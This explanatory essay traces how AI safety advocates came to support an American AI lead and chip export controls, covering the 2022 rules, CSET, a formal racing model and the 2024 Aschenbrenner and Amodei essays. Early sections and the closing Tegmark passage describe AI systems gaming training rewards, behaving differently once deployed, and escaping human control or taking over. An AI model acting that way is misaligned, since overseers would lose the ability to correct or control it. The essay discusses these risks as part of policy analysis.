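# How AI safety advocates came to share the China hawks' case for an American lead and chip export controls

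## What the two groups wanted before they agreed

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. China hawks believe the United States should confront and constrain China as a rival, whatever they think of AI risk. Safety advocates had mainly warned against racing, but from about 2019 some came to support two policies that hawks wanted for other reasons. The first was a democratic lead, in which the United States and its allies stay ahead of China in advanced AI. The second was export controls, which are government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and the machines that make them.

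### Safety advocates and hawks

Safety advocates worry most about loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain how this could happen in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers train AI with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Developers also see what a system does without knowing why, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently later. Even a system that isn't hostile could do harm by using up resources that people need.

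Many safety advocates belong to the effective altruism movement or take money from its donors. The movement tries to work out by evidence and argument how money and careers can do the most good. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given more than $4 billion across all causes on behalf of its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and had supported AI safety since 2015. It gives competition as its reason for funding the field, because companies collect the rewards of more capable AI at once while other people bear much of the risk. By September 2026 the movement was prominent enough for the Trump administration to attack it for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to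 Trump's AI villain*.

The hawks have no comparable movement, and they disagree about AI itself. Some expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, and want America to have it first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Others think the warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

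The two groups had some contact early on. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, among those meant to give governments better advice on matters such as "great power technology competition". Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that CSET was an early source of the idea of slowing China's AI by cutting off key technologies. Safety money helped pay for expertise on China, but the grants do not show that Open Philanthropy wanted a particular policy.

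### Why chips

Building an advanced AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, the computing power used to train and run it. Anyone who obtains a copy of the data or algorithms can use them, but chips are physical goods. Officials can count them, a chip in one company's data centre is unavailable to another, and the large data centres that house them are hard to hide. Few companies can make them. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the main American AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and most makers of the necessary machinery are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. A government with influence over a dozen companies can therefore affect most of the world's supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the main statement of this case. A country short of chips can still learn to do more with the ones it has, so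 a restriction slows it by an uncertain amount.

### The early case against racing

The best-known early statement of what safety advocates wanted is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference in California. The institute is a non-profit that works on large risks from technology. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) explained that the first team to a breakthrough takes the money, prestige and market, so every team has a motive to hurry.

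None of the 23 principles mentions China. The Future of Life Institute (2017) explained in a commentary that Race Avoidance concerned companies, while a separate principle against an "arms race" covered lethal autonomous weapons. The last principle comes closest to rejecting a national lead. It states that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

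*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined rivalry between nations over AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh each ran a research centre at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh's, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported that the paper won the best-paper award at a leading conference on AI and ethics. They finished it in November 2017, when China had just announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. They treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate hazards, either of which could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would favour collaboration.

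*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines, argued that the AI race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, whether it is real or only a narrative. On this view, a safety advocate who tells Washington that China is close behind may do damage even if the statement is true. Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shared the worry. Triolo quotes him warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

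### The "Racing to the precipice" model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already put the argument in mathematical form. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

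A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team trims its safety by a small amount ε:

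- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
- It adds ε of disaster risk to the races it would have won anyway. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The two balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), which leaves a chance of disaster of 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ is at least *en*. Below that point, the risk rises with enmity (*e*), because beating a rival becomes more valuable, and with the number of teams (*n*), because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

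Knowledge changes the calculation. When every team knows every capability, the most capable always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as *e*. With a rival close behind, the leader has to drop precautions or the rival will overtake by taking more risk. In an intermediate case each team knows only its own capability, and the weak teams gamble. With µ set at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

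| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger is lowest in every row when the teams know nothing about capabilities. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a large field is seldom one of the weak teams that took risks. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

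Armstrong and colleagues drew cooperative remedies from this: build trust between nations and groups, share discoveries, merge projects, and agree on common aims. Yet the formula *s* = Δ/*e* also suggests an argument for a lead, because a team can be careful without losing the race only if it is far ahead. The entente strategy of 2024, a plan for a coalition of democracies to gain an AI lead and withhold chips from rivals, relies on similar reasoning. But the formula also supports an objection, since a measure that extends the lead may increase enmity too. If a measure doubles the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.8 but also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader still chooses a safety level of 0.8.

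It is doubtful how far these results apply to the United States and China. The teams in the model draw their capabilities from the same range, know exactly what risk they run, and cannot bargain or stop the race. A government that thinks disaster impossible would take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

Some people kept making the case against racing after others changed their position. Rendall and colleagues restated it in October 2026, citing three dangers: the United States might be overtaken, the race might lead to war, and people might lose control of what they had built. The first two are familiar from older arms races, but the third means that the country that finishes first may not win.

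### Two reasons for restricting chips

Triolo traces the American controls to two sources. One was "compute governance", the idea among AI safety researchers that governments could manage dangerous AI by managing the hardware. The other was a Washington doctrine of "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily replace. In Triolo's account, safety advocates worried at first about misuse by anyone, then narrowed their concern to China in 2021 and 2022. The United States issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. Triolo, the source of this chronology, opposes the policy and thinks the narrowing was a mistake.

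A safety advocate can want controls because fewer organisations would then be able to train the most powerful systems, and a small number is easier to monitor and bring into an agreement. Controls might also give the leading developer more time, since a developer with no close rival can delay a release to test it. In the 2013 model, *n* falls and Δ grows. The benefit depends on how the leader uses the time. If American companies use a two-year lead to build faster, the controls will not have served their safety purpose, even if they slowed competitors.

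For China hawks, chip export controls succeed if they leave China with less compute, and so with weaker AI for its armed forces, intelligence services and economy. Some hawks also fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals for good. Bostrom discussed that idea early on, but according to Triolo, the context was whether AI development should be open or closed, and the idea was linked to great-power rivalry only later.

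The author of the newsletter post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* holds both motives. The post replies to Zilan Qian, who had argued that Americans who call the controls "AI safety" damage safety work with Chinese researchers. It answers that the controls do reduce existential risk by limiting how many people hold powerful AI, and that the dispute is over who those people should be. It concedes that Americans tend to assume it should be them. This is a large concession, because the argument for fewer actors gives no reason to prefer the United States. That preference requires a judgement about which government would be safer or more decent, which is more a question of politics than of AI.

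The two reasons also lead to different policies in some cases. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests stopping chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad access to computing power through the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous work. Someone worried about catastrophe could accept that, since the owner of the hardware can see how customers use it and switch it off, but someone who wants China to have weaker AI has little reason to. A reckless American laboratory should alarm the safety advocate as much as a Chinese one, but it need not trouble the hawk. Taiwan is a problem for both groups. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from the island, and they expect a race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

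### Four questions

People can back the same rule for different reasons without anyone having changed their mind. The harder thing to explain is a safety advocate who comes to hold the hawk's reasons as well. Reasoned agreement is convergence explained by arguments and evidence that would have persuaded people whatever their colleagues thought. Social convergence is convergence explained by funding, careers, access or the cost of disagreeing. Both can work on the same person, and private motives seldom leave a record. Four questions about the public record help to tell them apart:

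- Did the reasons come before the position? An argument that someone published while it was still unpopular is better evidence of reasoning than one that appeared after the policy had won.
- Did the position move with the evidence? New facts about China's progress, or about whether the controls work, should have shifted it in one direction or the other.
- Did it benefit its holder? A profitable opinion can be correct, but other people learn less from hearing it.
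- Did its holders answer objections? The ones that count most here came from their own side, from people who shared the fear of catastrophe and still opposed the race.

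## The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut off China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Earlier controls had targeted the Chinese military and particular companies, so ordinary Chinese technology firms could still buy the best American chips. Some of the officials behind the new rule had worked at CSET, a think tank that Open Philanthropy helped fund. Critics therefore took the rule as evidence that people worried about AI catastrophe were steering American policy on China.

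### What the rule restricted

The Commerce Department's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, required sellers to get a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or advanced chipmaking equipment. In most cases the bureau would presume that an application should be denied, which made the requirement close to a ban. Factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies could get case-by-case review for equipment.

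Most of these chips are made in factories outside the United States. The bureau applied its controls to them through the "foreign direct product" rule, which covers a foreign item if certain American technology, software or equipment was used to make it. A Taiwanese factory that uses American machines therefore has to comply with the controls.

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank that month, translated most of the limits into plain numbers. With the rule's own definition of a supercomputer, they were:

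| What the rule covered | Limit |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 300 trillion operations a second or more, and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second or more |
| Supercomputers | 100 petaflops or more (10¹⁷ calculations a second) at 64-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet |
| Equipment for logic chips, which do calculations | About 16 nanometres or smaller |
| Equipment for DRAM, a short-term memory | 18 nanometres or smaller |
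| Equipment for NAND, a long-term memory | 128 layers or more |

A smaller number of nanometres means a more advanced chip. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had only just begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, eight years after Intel. The rule denied the factory making them American equipment, including older models, and CSIS concluded that Washington wanted to shut the production line down.

The rule also restricted what Americans could do. Under older controls, they generally broke the law only if they knew their work served a forbidden use, such as building missiles. The bureau argued that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining its civilian and military industries, made it too hard to know where a factory's chips would end up. From 12 October, Americans needed a licence to supply or service equipment for making advanced chips in China, whatever the chips were for. Some who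 worked in China's chip industry stopped work within days for fear of breaking the law.

Transformer mistakenly lists model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, among the things the 2022 rule controlled. The rule covered hardware and the software and technical knowledge that go with it, and Washington did not restrict weights until January 2025. The difference matters to safety advocates because a ban on chips makes it harder for China to train a dangerous system but doesn't stop it from copying one.

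### The A100, the A800 and the revision of 2023

The 2022 rule covered an AI chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and data-transfer rate. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so officials used the transfer rate to pick out data-centre chips and spare those in game consoles. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) quotes the transfer-rate test, which adds up traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections except those to volatile memory.

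Nvidia's A100 was among the chips that the rule blocked, as Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) noted. To score a chip's speed, the bureau multiplied its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800, which is where the figure of 300 trillion comes from: 300 × 16 bits = 4,800. By Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a variant, the A800, with the same computing speed and a slower connection:

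| Chip | Speed score | Transfer rate | Licence needed in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 gigabytes a second | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 gigabytes a second | No |

The slower connection makes training one model across many chips less efficient, but a buyer can recover some of the loss with better software or more chips. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the transfer test, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800. The bureau explained that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily.

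Under a speed limit alone, Nvidia could also have avoided the controls by cutting the A100 in half and selling two chips that scored 2,496 each. The bureau therefore added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. Half an A100 would have the same density, because its score and area would both be halved. Under the revised rule, a chip with a density of at least 5.92 needed a licence if it scored at least 1,600, so both halves would have needed one. A second tier covered less dense chips, including those with a density as low as 1.6 if they scored at least 2,400.

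Ben Buchanan, who worked on the controls in the White House, has said he would have used the density measure from the start. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he also wished the government had restricted high-bandwidth memory sooner. He described a more aggressive option for chipmaking equipment, a blanket ban through the foreign direct product rule, but Washington negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan instead. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, mentioned a chart in which equipment exports to China doubled after the controls began.

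### As large a lead as possible

The bureau justified the rule on military and human rights grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to watch its citizens. In its explanation, the bureau described AI throughout as a tool for these purposes and did not mention AGI or loss of control.

President Biden's national security adviser had announced the broader aim three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States used to be content to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He said the sanctions on Russia had proved that export controls could harm an adversary and wear down its forces.

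A week before the rule, in a public Brookings conversation (*Global China*, 2022), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council explained how officials chose what to restrict. They saw no sense in controlling a technology that China could replicate overnight, or one that another country's companies would sell instead. Chipmaking equipment suited the policy because it takes years of engineering experience to copy. Chhabra called the goal "absolute advantage".

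This went beyond the advice of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The Commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It gave this advice in its March 2021 report to Congress, which European Sanctions' *US Commission recommends enhanced China semi-conductor export controls* (2021) covered at the time. Some critics wrongly date the advice to 2019, which reverses the order of events, since CSET researchers had published their proposals before the Commission's report. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was also a member of the Commission.

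The Commission's two generations was a minimum, so Sullivan did not contradict it, but he abandoned the idea that some particular lead would be enough. This is where hawks' reasons for wanting a lead differ from those of safety advocates. A hawk gains from every additional year, but in the 2013 model of an AI race, a lead beyond the margin needed for complete safety makes nobody safer.

### What Khan and Flynn proposed

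In January 2019, CSET was already warning the Commerce Department of substantial risks to national and global security if democracies lost their lead in AI (*ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, 2019). Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) repeated the warning a year later but opposed most of the controls then under discussion. Flynn argued that limits on general-purpose AI software would fail because companies already gave it away, and that they would drive researchers out of the United States and worsen the government's poor relations with Silicon Valley.

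Flynn thought chipmaking equipment was a much better target than chips. A single firm built the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and cost $116 million each. If the United States stopped selling chips while China could still buy the equipment, Chinese customers would turn to Chinese suppliers, who would use the income to improve. His example was the TaihuLight supercomputer. American controls kept Intel's Xeon processors out of it, and China used a processor of its own design instead. TaihuLight was then the world's fastest computer for two years.

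Flynn developed the plan with Saif Khan, a CSET researcher. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) considered which countries would have the world's leading chip factories. Each factory cost more than $10 billion, so the world could support only a few. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled over 90% of the equipment market, while China produced about 2%. Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three countries refused to supply China with equipment for chips of 45 nanometres and below, its share of world capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

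They still wanted to sell chips to China "for peaceful commercial purposes", but not to its military or for surveillance. These sales would deprive Chinese chip factories of customers and leave democracies with something to withhold if China misused the technology. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* likewise recommended barring exports of advanced chipmaking equipment but restricting only certain chip exports.

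The October rule adopted the plan for equipment but rejected the plan for chips, because it also stopped commercial sales. Allowing only civilian sales had worked badly. CSIS reports that after the Obama administration barred Intel from selling Xeons to Chinese military supercomputer centres in 2015, one of them, the National University of Defense Technology, kept buying them through shell companies. Flynn had used the same chips to show that a ban helps Chinese suppliers, while CSIS used them to show that buyers can evade a partial ban.

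Both arguments can be right, and together they explain why the rule depended so heavily on equipment. A complete ban on AI chips deals with the shell companies, but it gives Chinese chipmakers the customers that Flynn wanted to keep from them. Only a shortage of chipmaking equipment prevents those chipmakers from supplying them. If equipment sales to China did double after 2022, the controls were weakest on equipment, which Khan and Flynn had most wanted to restrict.

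Khan and Flynn gave the security establishment's reasons: weapons, surveillance, human rights and stability. Neither paper discusses human extinction or AI that escapes control. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, also by Khan, comes slightly closer, claiming that if democracies control the production of advanced chips, they can ensure that people develop AI and similar technologies "safely and ethically".

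### Did longtermists steer the policy?

Many effective altruists who work on AI risk are longtermists, who believe that protecting the distant future, above all by preventing human extinction, is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, called longtermists "key players" in the decision to impose the controls. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* went further, saying the rule gave every sign that CSET had carefully directed it.

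According to Transformer's summary of a WIRED report, several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the key work on the controls, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He urged Congress in September 2020 to control chipmaking equipment, and worked in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Khan testified for chip controls in the Senate in March 2021 and joined the National Security Council the next month. Flynn had helped run the Oxford institute's AI governance centre, and later stood for Congress with support from longtermist donors.

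They also read and commented on one another's work. Flynn thanked Matheny, Khan and Helen Toner, another CSET researcher, in his 2020 brief. Khan co-wrote a paper from the Oxford institute. In *AI Policy Levers* (2021), Fischer, Leung and colleagues thanked Flynn, Matheny, Toner and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

Buchanan's own account is better evidence than the two articles. He told ChinaTalk that the process began in 2021, when a small group arrived at the White House already convinced that computing power would decide the future of AI. He named Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. Several of them had written about the idea in 2019 and 2020, before work on the policy began. Sullivan gave them room to work while most of Washington was occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

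Buchanan traces his conviction to the "scaling laws", findings published in 2020 by Dario Amodei and others, which showed that AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power. Those findings would impress both someone who feared AI and someone who wanted to win with it, so they do not settle why he pushed for the rule. He says that the controls made sense without any belief in AGI, because the same chips help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. This was the official justification, and he may have had other motives, but nothing in the interview suggests that he was privately worried about extinction. He values the American lead because it gives the country time, and says that a country which wastes that time gets "zero points". He wants the time used to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

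The charge also uses the word "longtermist" loosely. The description fits Flynn and, judging from his record at Oxford, probably Matheny. For Chhabra and Buchanan, it is based on where they had worked. Some critics also count Schmidt, because he has warned about AI and given money to related causes. Readers disputed this in *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. One replied that plenty of people have voiced the same worry without being longtermists.

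Both parties in Congress also welcomed the rule, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Hawks might have got some version of it without help from anyone at CSET. The CSET group plausibly contributed the timing, a month before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, and the choice of AI computing as the target. This is an inference, since no document shows what the administration would have done without them.

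Others remember CSET as a moderating influence that debunked inflated claims about Chinese AI and opposed escalation. Its early papers partly support this. Flynn argued against restricting AI software, and he and Khan described China's hopes of building its own chipmaking equipment as "bleak" while others were warning that China would soon catch up. CSET is also well regarded among specialists. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Schneider told Toner that CSET had raised the standard of debate in Washington and praised its use of evidence on chip controls.

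The plan for equipment was hardly moderate, however. Khan and Flynn wrote that it would effectively end China's hope of competing in advanced chips, and they expected Chinese factories to face closure as their machines wore out. CSET's researchers made restrained estimates of what China could do and used them to show where American pressure would hurt most. Jacobin is right that people from CSET were central to the policy, but it goes too far in claiming that CSET directed the rule, because the officials had left the think tank and dropped its advice to keep selling chips.

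### How effective altruists judged the rule in October 2022

The controls surprised and divided users of the EA Forum that month, though longtermists might have been expected to welcome them if they had been the movement's own project. The first detailed discussion began within about a week, with a post that summarized the rule and listed open questions. Its author could not tell whether the controls would set Chinese AI back by years or decades. They might make war more likely by separating the two economies, or less likely by delaying the moment when China overtook the United States, which some scholars consider especially dangerous. The author was also surprised at how little anyone had said about the controls' effect on cooperation over pandemics and climate change.

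One participant expected the rule to slow Chinese AI by a few years but had serious doubts about it, partly because Washington could no longer offer American chips in return for safety standards once China had learned to manage without them. They also thought the rule raised the risk of war, and would rather lose Taiwan than increase the chance of nuclear war by 0.1%. Another predicted that Beijing would take the controls as the start of an arms race and invest more in AI. A third accepted that fewer competitors and an American lead might matter for safety, but thought the danger of conflict counted against the controls and did not claim to know which consideration was stronger.

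The sharpest disagreement was over whether American AI would be safer. A supporter of slowing China claimed that the country "more or less does not care" about existential risk from AI. Another participant asked for evidence that the Chinese government cared less than the American government, or was less able to regulate its companies. The supporter conceded that the answer was unclear, but argued that OpenAI and DeepMind took the risk seriously and had invested in safety, and that American policy would help them build advanced AI first. Someone else pointed out that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published principles in 2019 that called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Because the principles came from a research institute, they were weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do, but they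 showed that some Chinese researchers shared the concern.

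## Two essays of 2024 and the reply that the race is suicidal

The officials behind the chip controls justified them by pointing to what AI could do for China's armed forces and police. In 2024 two people from leading AI companies argued for an American lead because they expected AGI within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on a team at OpenAI that studied how to control superintelligence, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about the good that AI could do, in October. Within days Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that nobody could win such a race, because whoever built AGI first would lose control of it.

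### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Aschenbrenner extrapolated trends in computing power, spending and algorithms, and concluded that AI would be able to do any remote job by about 2027. AI would then speed up AI research, which he called an "intelligence explosion", and superintelligence would follow about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial digest on the EA Forum.

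In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because billions of automated scientists could work through a century of military technology in less than a decade. His example was the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion was fast. Such a lead might even defeat a nuclear deterrent, if better sensors found the rival's submarines and swarms of tiny drones disabled its missiles.

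He feared what the Chinese government would do with that power at home as well as abroad. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them, but robots could be perfectly obedient, so a regime might last forever. He wrote that he valued democracy because he did not know what the right values were and wanted people to be able to correct their mistakes.

American companies were well ahead in 2024, but Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up by outbuilding them and stealing what it lacked. The largest training centres would need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, and in ten years China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He praised the chip controls as "prescient", but judging by his figures, they would probably not hold China back for long. Huawei's best AI chip cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance.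 Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, made up less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips made up 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing was therefore at most 12% of the cost of a data centre, and tripling it would raise that cost by no more than 24%.

This calculation leaves out how many advanced chips China could make. Aschenbrenner accepted that nobody knew that number, and controls on chipmaking equipment work by limiting it.

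Theft worried him more. *Lock Down the Labs* pointed out that a finished AI system is a large file of weights, so anyone who copies the file has the system. He thought the methods for building AGI were in even more immediate danger, because companies were already developing them and thousands of employees had access. Aschenbrenner estimated that these secrets could be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, whereas the chip controls raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. By his account, Google DeepMind admitted that its security was at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gave some chance of withstanding the most capable states.

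He most feared that, just before the intelligence explosion, China would steal a system capable of doing AI research. The American lead would disappear, and both countries would race on with no time for precautions. He wanted data centres with no outside connections, strict vetting of staff and a large role for the government. These measures would slow American companies, but he thought it better to work at 90% of full speed and keep the results than to work at full speed for China's benefit.

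Aschenbrenner also gave a safety reason for wanting a lead. Developers might need to delay by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power to research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but one only two months ahead could not, much as in the 2013 model of an AI race.

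Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building more. But if a few months' head start in superintelligence is decisive, a country that breaks a treaty can win outright. He therefore wanted to negotiate only after it was clear that America would win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

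Parts of Aschenbrenner's plan are hard to reconcile. If months are decisive, a leader that pauses for six of them has to be very sure how far behind its rival is, but he expected the rival to be spying and building in secret. The offer would also come at a dangerous time, because China has its strongest reason to attack American data centres when it sees that it is about to lose for good. Aschenbrenner knew this and hoped the offer would prevent an attack, but he expected the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous".

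*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the EA Forum, objected to treating AI as a matter of national security. It argued that doing so makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner described more likely, because governments respond to threats against the nation with military force and deterrence. In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had given a similar warning about talk of a race. The objection implies that publishing his premises did some harm, even if they are all true. Aschenbrenner was also starting an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to profit if people believed his forecasts.

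### The entente strategy

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), reached a similar policy from a different worry. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. It would make propaganda and surveillance more effective, which helps autocrats. He concluded that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, and his "current guess" at how to get it was an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies:

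1. Secure the supply chain for AI.
2. Scale quickly, which means building larger and more capable systems as fast as possible.
3. Block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
4. Use AI to gain clear military superiority, which he called the stick.
5. Share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that support the coalition, which he called the carrot.

As more countries joined, the coalition's opponents would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. The coalition's advantage might be temporary at first, but Amodei hoped that democracies could make it last. He called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He warned that this would be very difficult and would take extraordinarily good judgement about when to use the stick and when to use the carrot.

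The carrot had a precedent in President Eisenhower's 1953 speech "Atoms for Peace", which led to American help with civilian nuclear power for countries that accepted limits on weapons. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) had already applied the idea to AI in July, proposing that the United States and its democratic allies lead in the technology and use their position for global security and prosperity.

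Amodei wanted the lead because authoritarian states might overpower democracies and might abuse their own citizens. China hawks would agree with both reasons, and neither concerns loss of control. The entente passage does not explain how a coalition that scales quickly would avoid the safety disasters he had warned of in 2017. Aschenbrenner at least wanted to use some of the lead to work on safety. Amodei may have left the danger out because he was describing a future in which AI goes well. Still, one of the best-known people in AI safety was now recommending chip controls and military superiority for the hawks' reasons. The advice to scale quickly also suited his company, Anthropic, which was trying to do so and later campaigned for the chip controls.

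In a footnote, Amodei credited roughly the same strategy to a forthcoming RAND paper, which he said was titled "entente strategy". RAND is a research organisation that has advised the American government since the early Cold War, and its president since 2022 has been Jason Matheny, who founded CSET. RAND does not seem to have published a paper under that title, and its researchers have also recommended quite different policies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposed that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and learn to counter an enemy's AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. These measures were meant to get the country through the transition to AGI whatever happened.

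### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) quoted Amodei's plan at length and called it a delusion. He argued that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but that in a "suicide race" both sides lose if either one finishes. If the West adopted the entente strategy, he wrote, China would almost certainly race too, and both would neglect safety to win. Tegmark pointed out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agreed with him that AI could take over and differed only in predicting that they would keep control.

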